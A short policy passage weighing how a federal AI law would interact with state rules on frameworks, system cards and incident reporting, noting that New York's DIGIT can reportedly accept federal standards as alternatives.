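If a federal law replaced the state rules, companies would lose only the work specific to each state, and could probably reuse much of their frameworks and system cards. Adding a federal incident report to the state ones could instead raise costs. New York could avoid this because, according to Davis Polk, DIGIT can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting.
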